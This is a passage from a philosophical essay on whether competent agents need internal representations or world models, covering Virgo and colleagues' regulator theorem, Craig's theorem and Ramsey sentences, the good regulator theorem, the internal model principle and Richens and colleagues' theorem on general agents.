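update(*B*, *a*, *s*) = {*y*′ : *e*(*y*, *a*) = (*y*′, *s*) for some *y* in *B*}.

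The map is consistent if, for every *x* and *s*,

update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

The agent can forget things, so its new belief can be vaguer than the evidence allows, but it must not rule out anything that is still possible.

To prove the theorem, let ψ(*x*) be the set of all *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. If *y* is in ψ(*x*), the next pair is also in *R* by forward closure, so the new environment state is in the set that ψ assigns to the agent's new state, as consistency requires. The argument also works in reverse. Because *R* lies inside *G*, the agent also "believes" at every step that its goal is satisfied.

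For the thermostat, ψ(heating) is {18, 19, 20} and ψ(off) is {19, 20, 21}. If it is heating, the temperature after one more step must be 19, 20 or 21, and if the sensor then reports "high", it must be 21. The thermostat switches off, and the observer credits it with the belief that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21. This belief is true, although it loses the information that the temperature is exactly 21. If somebody opens a window and the room falls to 15 degrees, the thermostat will be heating, and its belief that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20 will be false.

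This seems to settle what "heating" means, which the wiring alone could not do, but only because the observer has chosen a goal. An observer who is content with anything from 17 to 22 degrees can use a larger regulating set, in which "heating" means "between 17 and 21". If someone connected the same device to a water tank whose level rises and falls in the same way, then under the theorem it would have beliefs about water. Dennett used the tank to argue that a thermostat has too few links with the world for its states to have a rich meaning. A thermostat that could also see people shivering, buy fuel and reason about winters in Winnipeg would work in far fewer environments, so there would be fewer sensible ways to interpret it.

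Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. Like Dennett, they add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

Virgo and colleagues also accept that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so ψ assigns it one belief, that the world is somewhere in *R*. Since *R* only leads to *R*, the doorstop can hold this belief for ever without inconsistency. The environment may be very complicated, but nothing in the doorstop varies with it. In contrast, when a detective eliminates suspects one by one, the belief that an observer attributes to the detective changes with each clue. The theorem covers both cases and does not measure how far a system is from the doorstop. It also applies only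 to deterministic systems that change in steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to chance events is not straightforward.

The proof is short because *R* and ψ contain the same information in different forms. The theorem is therefore secure, but saying that a system has a model adds little to saying that it succeeds until someone shows that the attributed beliefs vary in a useful way. Dennett asked whether such a description of a lectern predicts anything new, and that seems the right question to ask about the doorstop too.

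### Competence without representations

Some researchers prefer not to attribute representations to such systems at all. In the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Simple behaviours such as avoiding obstacles ran side by side and responded directly to the sensors. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, notes that these robots coped better with real environments than earlier ones had. He compares this to a person crossing a city, who may only need to recognise the few corners at which to turn and can follow the streets between them.

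In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that James Watt's steam governor controls an engine's speed without representing it. Two hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary device that measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates a correction. Watt's governor performs none of these steps. The angle of the arms covaries with the speed, but each continuously affects the other, and van Gelder thought this relation was too close and intricate to call representation. William Bechtel replied that the angle carries information about the speed and that the valve uses it. The governor could also satisfy a version of the theorem, so an observer might credit it with beliefs about the engine. Van Gelder could accept that description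 and still deny that any part of the governor stands for anything.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take the argument further, holding that basic perception and action have no content because covariation alone never makes anything true or false. Content comes with language and shared practices. This nearly reverses the interface view. A passenger's flinch from smoke would represent nothing, while the thought "this is an emergency" could be true or false because the passenger has learned to use the word "emergency".

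Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that the favourite examples are too easy. Some problems are "representation-hungry", meaning that they require an agent to deal with what is absent or merely possible, or with things that belong together but don't look alike physically. The speed of a steam engine acts on the governor at every moment, but emergencies have no common look or smell, and a passenger planning an escape has to consider exits that are out of sight.

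Keijzer thinks this kind of reply has closed the debate too early. He argues that cognitive science needs representations to explain how behaviour can succeed when the senses supply too little information. In his view, covariation can't explain this because it depends on the missing input. The explanation requires an internal model, and he doubts that the representation-like states in dynamical theories are such models.

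He describes a robot that does have one. Christopher Longuet-Higgins built the robot, which moves around a table without any sensor for the edge. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which move a table-shaped piece of sandpaper beneath its base. When a small wheel meets the ridge at the paper's edge, a circuit closes and a bell rings for help. If somebody lifted the robot and put it down elsewhere on the table, the small wheels would be in the wrong place on the paper and the robot might drive off the edge. It is hard to explain that accident without saying that the robot misrepresented its position, whereas the governor cannot go wrong in a comparable way.

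### Agents that contradict themselves

An observer who explains an agent's behaviour by its beliefs and desires has to choose beliefs and desires that make sense together. Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that instrumentalists, who hold that to represent something is to display a certain pattern of behaviour, therefore build coherence into their account. Realists identify representations with particular internal states. Each state can have its content regardless of the others, so realists need not assume that an agent's representations cohere.

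The theorem about regulators illustrates his point. In the theorem's terms, an agent's beliefs are contradictory when ψ(*x*) is the empty set, because no state of the world would make them true. But an agent that starts in the regulating set never enters such a state. A successful regulator therefore has consistent beliefs under this interpretation, however complicated its internal workings are.

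Suppose a program that keeps a household in toilet paper stores the number of rolls in two records, and after a fault one record is 30 and the other is 10. It uses the second to decide when to order and shows the first to anyone who asks. From the intentional stance, it is unclear how many rolls the program believes there are. Dennett accepts that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. An engineer would find two records of the same cupboard, at least one of them wrong. Dennett could reply that the engineer has moved to the design stance. But the engineer can't call a record wrong without treating it as standing for the number of rolls, and it stands for that number even though the program as a whole has no settled belief. I think this is the best reason to be a realist about at least some internal states.

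Shea draws a lesson from this point for realists, though he does not use it to argue for realism. Realists have to explain why an agent's separate states usually work together. Someone at a buffet who wants both the food and the good opinion of friends will get neither by acting on one goal and undoing it a moment later. Agents need some mechanism that weighs their goals fairly stably, and they need it more as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex. Shea thinks that most accounts of AI agency have overlooked this, and that engineers who want to build such agents will have to design or train the coherence into them.

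## Can an internal construct be removed without loss?

Philosophers have tested constructs by removing them. If an agent or a theory can still do everything it did before a term was removed, the term seems to be a convenience with no counterpart of its own in the world. "Emergency" seemed removable in the Underground example, since compiled rules led straight from a fire to the alarm button. But there are several ways to remove a term, and they don't all preserve the same things.

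### Shorthand and hidden things

Psychologists in the 1940s used unobserved quantities, such as "drive" and "habit strength", to explain how rats learn. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) pointed out that their colleagues used such terms in two ways, which correspond roughly to Reichenbach's abstracta and illata. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation among observed quantities. Electrical resistance is an example, because a wire has a resistance of 5 ohms if 10 volts drive 2 amps through it. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, involves the claim that something unobserved exists.

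The psychologist Clark Hull calculated habit strength, *H*, from four things an experimenter can measure:

*H* = *M* (1 − exp(−*kw*)) × exp(−*jt*) × exp(−*ut*′) × (1 − exp(−*iN*)).

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* its delay, *t*′ the interval between the signal and the response, and *N* the number of rewards. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl named the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement". They could have multiplied the brackets together in other combinations to define 15 equivalent sets of variables, all of which would fit the data from the same rats equally well. To decide whether cumulative reinforcement really exists, one can only check whether the equation is correct.

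Gases are different. Physicists can derive the law that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature by assuming that a gas consists of tiny colliding particles. But they can't derive the existence of the particles from the law, which could hold for every gas ever measured even if the particles didn't exist.

A term can shift from one use to the other without anyone saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is Freud's libido, which may begin as a general name for sexual needs. Later, libido is said to flow, get dammed up and turn into anxiety, although the nervous system has no pipes that could carry it.

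Shorthand can also carry a factual claim if it has more than one definition. Physicists can measure an electric current by how much silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. Anyone who defines "current" in both ways is committed to the claim that the two measurements agree, which could have been false. Similarly, if a passenger defines an emergency both as anything on the railway company's list and as any situation that makes calling for help worthwhile, they are committed to the claim that the company chose its list well.

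### Definitions and unfolding

According to *Definition II*, the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski first set out the two rules that a proper definition obeys. It must always be possible to eliminate the defined term, and the definition must not allow anyone to prove anything new about the old terms.

Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, uses floating bodies to illustrate how a theoretical term can be eliminated. The generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better law is that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, its weight divided by its volume, is less than the liquid's. A hollow iron ball that weighs 4 kilograms and takes up 5 litres has a specific gravity of 0.8 kilograms per litre, which is less than water's 1, so it floats. Replacing "specific gravity" with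 "weight divided by volume" throughout leaves the predictions unchanged.

A ball has a specific gravity even if we can define the term "specific gravity" away. Hempel observes that such terms still refer to something if the theory containing them is true. So being able to describe the facts without a term does not show that nothing in the world corresponds to it.

Unfolding a logic program works like substituting a definition. It replaces each of the passenger's rules about emergencies with four, one each for fires, attacks, illnesses and accidents. The new rules give the same answers to every question that doesn't mention emergencies, as long as the original program had no other way of concluding that there is an emergency. But if the driver announces an emergency without explaining what has happened, only a passenger with the original rules can act on the announcement, because none of the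 new rules has an emergency as a condition.

Unfolding also has trouble removing terms whose definitions mention the term itself. Unfolding "*X* + 2 is even if *X* is even" gives "*X* + 4 is even if *X* is even", which still contains "even". The process can go on for ever, producing a separate fact for 0, 2, 4 and so on. A mathematician can avoid this by defining an even number as twice a whole number, but only in a language that already has multiplication or addition.

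There is an exact test for whether a theory defines a term. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2026) explains that a theory cannot define a term if two situations satisfy the theory and differ only in that term. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". If no such pair exists, then some formula in the remaining vocabulary defines the term.

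Suppose the passenger believes only that fires produce smoke. That belief allows smoke to come from a machine as well as a fire, so smoke doesn't define fire. The clauses about emergencies don't quite define "emergency" either, because they allow emergencies of unlisted kinds. They define it once the passenger adds that nothing else counts as an emergency, which reasoning with minimal models does automatically. Van Benthem thinks scientific terms for unobserved things can seldom be defined by what scientists observe, except where someone has introduced a term for mathematical convenience.

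### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel considers an argument that even a theoretical term without a definition can be removed. Scientists use theoretical terms to infer some observations from others. If a term does this successfully, those observations must be reliably connected, and a law could state the connection directly, so the term is unnecessary. A term that doesn't do this is unnecessary anyway. Hempel calls this the theoretician's dilemma. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had drawn a similar conclusion about psychology, where the terms refer to states inside the animal that link its circumstances to its behaviour. He recommended studying behaviour directly as a function of the conditions that produce it.

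In 1953 the logician William Craig proved a theorem that makes the argument precise. Ketland sets out the proof in *Craig's Theorem*. Suppose a computer can list all the consequences of a theory. It can then pick out those that mention only observable things and list them as *F*(0), *F*(1), *F*(2) and so on. This list may not serve as a set of axioms, because there may be no way to tell whether a given sentence will ever appear on it. Craig replaced each *F*(*n*) with *n* + 1 copies of itself joined by "and", so *F*(2) becomes "*F*(2) and *F*(2) and *F*(2)". To check whether a sentence is an axiom, one counts the copies, runs the original list to that position and compares the item there with the repeated sentence. Repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content, so the new axioms imply exactly the observational consequences of the old theory.

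Craig's method preserves every deduction from one observation to another. It loses simplicity, since it always produces infinitely many axioms, even when a few would be enough. Scientists also still need the original theory to generate the axioms. The philosopher Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery" and complained that the result does not explain anything in terms of a few basic principles.

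Craig's method also loses a common kind of reasoning. In Hempel's example, a small theory contains two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "ignites at 30°C". White phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. It ignites at 30°C, and anything that ignites at 30°C bursts into flame in warmer air. Apart from truths of logic, this theory has no observational consequences, because its axioms don't let us *deduce* that anything is white phosphorus. Craig's version of it is therefore empty. Yet a chemist who finds all five signs in one sample will reasonably conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and keep it cool. The passenger's step from smoke to fire is similar. Craig's method keeps only what follows with certainty, so it can discard an inference that would prevent an injury.

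The Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey, keeps more. One replaces each theoretical term with a variable and prefixes the claim that something fits. For white phosphorus, it reads:

*There are properties φ and ψ such that everything with φ has the five signs and also has ψ, and everything with ψ bursts into flame in air above 30°C.*

A theory's Ramsey sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) confirms. It also preserves the connections among the unobserved properties. It loses only their names, and in Kowalski's view the names of predicates don't matter. Hempel objects that it gets rid of hidden properties "only in letter", since it still asserts that they exist.

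Even that assertion can be weak. If any collection of things counts as a property, two empty collections make the sentence about phosphorus true, whatever the world is like. To support the chemist's prediction, φ has to be a genuine kind of stuff, whose samples are alike in ways nobody has checked yet. Some philosophers therefore restrict the variables to natural kinds, a restriction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in connection with definitions of theoretical terms. The resulting theory still asserts that white phosphorus exists, though it has no name for it.

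A Ramsey sentence can still rule out more than the observational consequences do. Van Benthem takes the theory of the order of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and adds a theoretical term for a non-empty set of numbers with no smallest member. This adds no new first-order consequences about order, so the natural numbers satisfy everything Craig's method would keep. But they don't satisfy the Ramsey sentence, because every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member.

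Ramsey's method also has a practical drawback for an agent that keeps learning. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose later sentences make no complete claim on their own. An agent that learned something new about φ would have to insert it into the one long sentence. It couldn't store the new fact separately, because "something fits the theory and is poisonous" and "something fits the theory and is not poisonous" might both be true, of different things.

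Rudolf Carnap brought the names back by adding the conditional that if the Ramsey sentence is true, so is the original theory. The Ramsey sentence then contains the factual claim, and the conditional only settles how to use the names. David Lewis went further in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and defined the terms. On his method, "white phosphorus" means the thing that plays a certain part in the theory, provided that exactly one set of things fits the theory as a whole. If nothing fits, or several sets do, the term refers to nothing. Because such a definition points to something hidden, a term can be definable in Lewis's sense and still be a hypothetical construct.

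Hempel himself answered that the dilemma rests on a false premise, namely that theories serve only to deduce observations from other observations. He held that they should also support probable inferences, suggest new hypotheses and be economical.

### What one category saves

An internal construct can reduce the number of rules an agent needs. Suppose a passenger knows of 20 dangers and 15 responses, and every danger calls for every response. Linking each danger directly to each response takes 20 × 15 = 300 rules. With the category "emergency", the passenger needs only 35, because 20 rules classify the dangers as emergencies and 15 link emergencies to the responses. A newly discovered danger requires 15 more direct rules, but only one rule if the passenger has the category.

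That is why the category helps with learning from few examples. A passenger who hears that a chemical spill is an emergency learns 15 responses in one lesson. But a passenger who wrongly counts a harmless smell as an emergency learns 15 bad rules at once. The category also suits only some situations. Direct rules can pair the dangers and responses in 2³⁰⁰ patterns, while a single category, with each danger and each response either linked to it or not, allows fewer than 2³⁵. If a gas leak makes one of the 15 responses dangerous, a passenger with direct rules drops one of the 300, but a passenger with the category has to add an exception.

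The same economy appears with probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI safety, imagined in 2008 a factory that sorts objects with five features. Most are either blue, egg-shaped, furry, luminous and full of vanadium, or red, cubic, smooth, dark and full of palladium. He called them "bleggs" and "rubes". Five features with two values each give 32 combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a complete description needs 31 numbers. Now suppose that there are two hidden classes, and that within each class the features are independent of one another. With *c* for the class, the probability of a combination is

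*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*₅) = Σ *P*(*c*) *P*(*x*₁ | *c*) × … × *P*(*x*₅ | *c*), summed over both classes.

This needs one number for how common bleggs are, and two for each feature, its probability among bleggs and among rubes. That makes 11.

| Features | Numbers for the full distribution | Numbers with one hidden class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 41 |

Anyone can remove the class by working out the sum for all 32 combinations, and every probability will stay the same, but learning will be slower. After 20 objects, at least 12 of the 32 combinations have never appeared, and a learner that treats each combination separately has no data about them. A learner that assumes two classes can use every object to improve its estimates for all five features. Suppose bleggs and rubes are equally common, and each blegg feature has a probability of 0.9 in bleggs and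 0.1 in rubes. Seeing that an object is blue then raises the probability that it glows from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This faster learning relies on the assumption that features are independent within each class, which may be false. If furriness and glow go together even among bleggs, the 11 numbers will never describe the objects correctly, however many the learner sees, whereas the 31 eventually will.

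Whether the saving is evidence that bleggs are a real kind depends on how the data could have turned out. With only 11 numbers, the model can't fit just any set of objects. It implies, for instance, that

cov(colour, shape) × cov(surface, glow) = cov(colour, surface) × cov(shape, glow),

where cov is covariance, a measure of how strongly two features vary together. Measurements could easily violate this. If they don't, something common probably lies behind the features. It needn't be a pair of classes, however, since a hidden quantity that varies by degrees can produce the same equality. Nor is saving numbers peculiar to hidden classes. A model with one number for each feature and one for each pair needs only 15, and it contains nothing hidden.

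Psychologists face this question when they infer a latent variable, such as intelligence, from test scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that one can interpret latent variable models consistently only by treating the variable as real. Their argument is persuasive if the psychologist uses intelligence to explain why the scores go together, but someone who just wants a compact table of scores isn't claiming that intelligence explains anything. With the 300 rules, 35 may be enough simply because the railway company wrote one procedure for everything on its list.

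### Idle beliefs and leftover questions

Yudkowsky used his bleggs to explain why some questions seem to remain when there is nothing left to find out. In one network, five units, one for each feature, all connect to a central unit for "blegg". The central unit can still be undecided after all five features are fixed, so it feels as if there is a further fact about whether the object is *really* a blegg. A network that connects the features directly to one another has no central unit, so this question doesn't arise. He thought people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet likewise had nothing left to find out, since they already knew its mass and orbit.

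This depends on the list of features being complete. Under the probabilities above, an object with three blegg features and two rube features has a 90% chance of being a blegg. If it has an unchecked sixth feature that follows the same pattern, the class still matters, because it makes the blegg value of that feature 82% likely. If there is no sixth feature, the 90% is no use for predicting anything further. So "Is it really a blegg?" can become an empty question once the laboratory has tested every feature.

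Some beliefs never affect what a person expects of the thing they are about. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argued that beliefs should "pay rent" by constraining what a person expects to experience. In his example, a professor teaches a student that a certain novelist is a "post-utopian". When asked what this implies, the student answers that the novels show "colonial alienation". The student connects the two ideas but wouldn't expect any sentence of the novels to be different if the author weren't a post-utopian. The student can use the belief only to predict which answer the professor will mark as correct.

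Kowalski's connection-graph procedure can easily find and delete a clause with an unlinked condition. A circle of clauses that link only to one another would be harder to notice, because every condition in it has a link. Yudkowsky's test finds the circle by checking whether anything in it ever leads to an expectation about experience. The theory of white phosphorus passes because it changes what a chemist expects, even though no observation follows from it with certainty. "Emergency" also passes, as long as it leads passengers to expect the driver to stop the train.

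### Genes, caloric and citizenship

If simply removing the construct doesn't settle the question, three tests remain. The first is whether the construct can be defined in other terms, without referring to something hidden. The second is whether it leads to predictions beyond the observations that suggested it. The third is whether changing the thing it supposedly refers to changes what should depend on that thing.

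The gene began as little more than shorthand. Edward Lewis (1998), in *Thomas Hunt Morgan and his legacy*, dates the work that won Morgan the Nobel Prize from 1910, when he discovered a fruit fly with white eyes. Morgan and his students inferred genes from the proportions of offspring with various traits. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, Morgan (1934) remarked that geneticists didn't agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to breeding experiments. He was largely right about those experiments, because a statement about the position of a gene summarised how often two traits separated from one generation to the next.

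Even so, genes had already led to new predictions. In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used how often two genes were separated in inheritance as a measure of the distance between them, and arranged several genes along a line. If B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C should be roughly the sum of the two shorter ones, and for genes close together it was. The line could still have been a fiction that summarised the results, but interventions made that much harder to believe. Hermann Muller reported in 1927 that X-rays greatly increased the rate of mutation in flies. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues transferred purified DNA from one strain of bacteria to another, and the recipients' descendants inherited a trait of the donor strain. An enzyme that destroyed DNA prevented this, while enzymes that destroyed protein did not. By then a table of breeding results could no longer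 replace the gene. Biologists still disagree about exactly which stretches of DNA count as one gene, but much of that disagreement is a leftover question of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

Many scientists of the late 18th century believed that an invisible fluid called caloric flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Part of the theory was harmless shorthand. Mixing a litre of water at 80°C with a litre at 20°C gives water at close to 50°C, and "the caloric spread out evenly" is one way to summarise many such measurements. The theory also made successful predictions. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound was about 15% too low, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, corrected it by allowing for the heat that appears when a sound wave compresses the air.

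Putnam (1975) argued that it would be a miracle for theories about gravitational fields or curved space-time to predict so well if no such things existed. Caloric is an awkward case for this argument. A defender can reply that Laplace's correction depended on the fact that compressed air gets warmer, not on the existence of a fluid. That seems right, but then a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that were needed to make it.

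Caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat, failed the test of intervention. In 1798 Count Rumford described using a blunt tool to bore a cannon under water. The water boiled after two and a half hours, and the friction went on producing heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machine. If heat were a fluid that nobody could create, it should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule warmed water by stirring it with paddles, and found that the same amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. Physicists then dropped the fluid but kept the arithmetic for working out the temperatures of mixtures, so removing caloric lost almost nothing of value.

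British citizenship is hard to define explicitly, even though the British Nationality Act, which Kowalski uses as an example of rules close to logical form, sets out how a person can acquire, renounce or lose it. A child born in Britain is a citizen if, among other possibilities, a parent is a citizen, so unfolding the rule leads to the parents, then to the grandparents, and stops only at someone who qualified in another way. People who apply for naturalisation must also satisfy the Secretary of State that they meet the requirements, so facts about the applicant alone are not enough to define who qualifies, because the outcome depends partly on what an official concludes.

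Citizenship is useful for prediction, since someone who knows that a traveller is a British citizen can predict which queue she will join at the airport and whether the border officer will let her in. Intervening on citizenship also has effects. If the Secretary of State lawfully deprives a man of his citizenship, border officers start to treat him differently, even though nothing in his body changes. Parliament could change the status of thousands of people overnight by amending the Act, but redefining "gene" would not change how the flies inherit white eyes.

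These tests therefore don't sort constructs neatly into real and unreal. Citizenship is real enough to keep a person out of a country, but it exists because people accept and apply rules. "Emergency" may be like that on the Underground, if the driver and station staff use the same list as the passenger. A category that one passenger made up and nobody else used could still shorten 300 rules to 35, but amending it would change only what that passenger did.

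## Does competent action require a model of the world?

A passenger who stores a direct rule for every danger doesn't need the category "emergency". An agent that stored a direct rule for everything would have a policy, which determines its next action from its history and goal. But it might have no world model, meaning enough internal information to predict how the environment changes, including in response to actions. The theorems since 1970 that have seemed to rule out competent agents without world models use "model" in very different senses, and the older ones prove less than people often claim.

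### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light differ from shot to shot. Call the situation *S*, the hunter's response *R* and the outcome *Z*, which *S* and *R* determine together. The obvious definition of a good regulator is one that keeps *Z* among the good outcomes, here the hits. The proof uses another definition, on which a regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

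*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies, so a hunter who always misses does as well by this definition as one who always hits.

According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the situation, *R* = *h*(*S*). To prove this, suppose that in one situation an optimal regulator's response sometimes leads to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator gives in one situation must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest one always gives the same response in that situation, so its response is a function of the situation.

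Conant and Ashby call this function a model, and conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must form models of its environment. But a function can give the same value for every input. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is still a function of where the hole is, but it contains no information about the hole.

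The theorem also covers only some good regulators. It shows that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator responds as a function of the situation, but a golfer who varied the angle at random would also succeed every time. Although Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist, they dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. But Thobani points out that a noisy regulator may be easier to build than one without noise.

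### The internal model principle

Control theorists began to prove more demanding results in the 1970s, known together as the internal model principle. Suppose a car on cruise control climbs a long, steady hill. A controller that opens the throttle in proportion to the current shortfall in speed can't hold the set speed exactly, because at that speed the shortfall is zero and so is the extra throttle. A controller that adds up past shortfalls can hold it, because the sum stops changing once the speed is right, and its stored value provides the extra throttle the hill requires. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would have to generate matching waves itself, because at the right speed there would be no error to follow.

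Wonham (2018) states the principle as two claims about a very general class of systems. If a controller works by error feedback and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If regulation also stays perfect when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. In Thobani's account, the proof makes four assumptions about the environment, the controller and the "plant", the thing under control:

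- The state of the environment determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- While regulation is perfect, one could work out the environment's initial state from the full sequence of the controller's states.
- The system settles into a set of good states.
- In a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one.

The conclusion is that the controller's state is a one-to-one function of the environment's state. This excludes the putter, because its state stays the same when the environment's state changes.

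The controller may still not match a particular thing in the world. The stored sum in the cruise control matches the total load on the car, so a steep hill and a gentler hill with a headwind can produce the same sum. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) quotes Wonham's description of the environment as a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for whatever disturbances the controller has to cancel.

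In the comments on *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation*, a reader complained that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The respondent largely agreed, but added that Wonham thinks real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes the result depend on how well the assumptions identify systems that use models, and Thobani argues that they do this badly.

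Thobani's main counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. The "environment" is the height of the ground under the front wheel, along with its next change. The change halves at each step until it is smaller than 0.1, after which the ground is level. The spring's length is a one-to-one function of the ground's height, and the bicycle meets all four assumptions. But the spring doesn't predict the ground. Its length matches the ground's height because the ground constantly pushes on it, and the match would end as soon as someone lifted the wheel.

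One could repair the principle by requiring the controller to keep matching the environment without further input. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. At time 0, either a high wave throws the rock up the beach or a low wave drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there. Radioactive decay in the rock acts as a clock. So a rock on the beach corresponds to a high wave at even times and a low wave at odd times, and a rock on the seabed corresponds to the reverse. Grouped this way, the rock's states match the waves forever.

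Thobani thinks that a person generally couldn't work out the state of the environment from such a system without an infinitely long list of the system's states. That seems too strong for this rock, since someone who could read the clock would only need to check whether the time was odd or even. But the rock doesn't use the match, and Thobani proposes that a genuine model makes predictions that an agent uses to guide its behaviour. The cruise control comes much closer to this, because its throttle depends on the stored sum. So the objection shows only that satisfying the principle isn't enough to have a model, not that controllers lack models.

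### A robot that places bets

A newer theorem, from *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns an agent that can pursue many different goals. Its environment has a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions, and a fixed probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities with a known limit on their error.

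A simple goal names some states or actions and says whether the agent must reach or perform them now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals that the agent must achieve in order form a sequence, and the depth of the sequence is the number of goals in it. The agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of a set of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

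The agent can be imperfect, but its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard of competence for every composite goal up to depth *n*, whatever its design or training. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

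Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first actions can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose that the maintenance robot has to deal with a sticky door, which opens on 30% of pushes. An engineer gives it this goal:

*Either flash your lamp, then push the door ten times, with at most* k *openings; or ring your bell, then push the door ten times, with more than* k *openings.*

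The robot returns to the door after each push, and there is no time limit. Its only useful decision is whether to start with the lamp or the bell, because it cannot control the door. The better choice depends on how often the door opens.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | bell |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | bell |
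| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | lamp |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | lamp |

As the engineer raises *k*, the best policy switches from bell to lamp at 3, the median number of openings, so the engineer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the switch would come at the same place if the probability were 0.33. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could bet on the lamp when *k* is 2, since the lamp's 0.38 chance of winning is more than half the bell's 0.62, or on the bell when *k* is 3. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the engineer's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

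More pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two steps to the goal, getting to the door to push it and seeing the result, and the signal adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. For a true probability *P* and an estimate *P̂*, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51. Lowering that limit to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001, about a hundred times as great. Even an agent with a δ of 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, reveals the probability to within 0.1 at depth 501.

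The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opens on one push in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can be competent at that depth and still treat the door as permanently shut.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. The theorem doesn't apply to his robots, which had only a few fixed behaviours. It agrees better with the simulations in which a variety of goals made perception more truthful, because in both cases agents need to match the world when they have a range of goals.

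### Goals that end at the next step

A second theorem covers goals that an agent must achieve with its very next step, rather than through a long sequence. To be the best possible at every such goal, the agent needs only a table that lists the best action for each state and each set of desired outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such a table doesn't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1. In a world where every action had the same effects, all actions would be equally good, so any table would be optimal, whatever the probability that the door opens.

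An agent with immediate goals still needs some knowledge of the world. If pushing is more likely than waiting to open the door, the robot's table has to list pushing. Unless actions tie, an engineer can learn from the table how they rank for each outcome, but not whether the door opens on 30% of pushes or on 90%. The engineer can learn more from a bet about ten pushes because it compares different numbers of successes for the same action.

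### What the experiment tested

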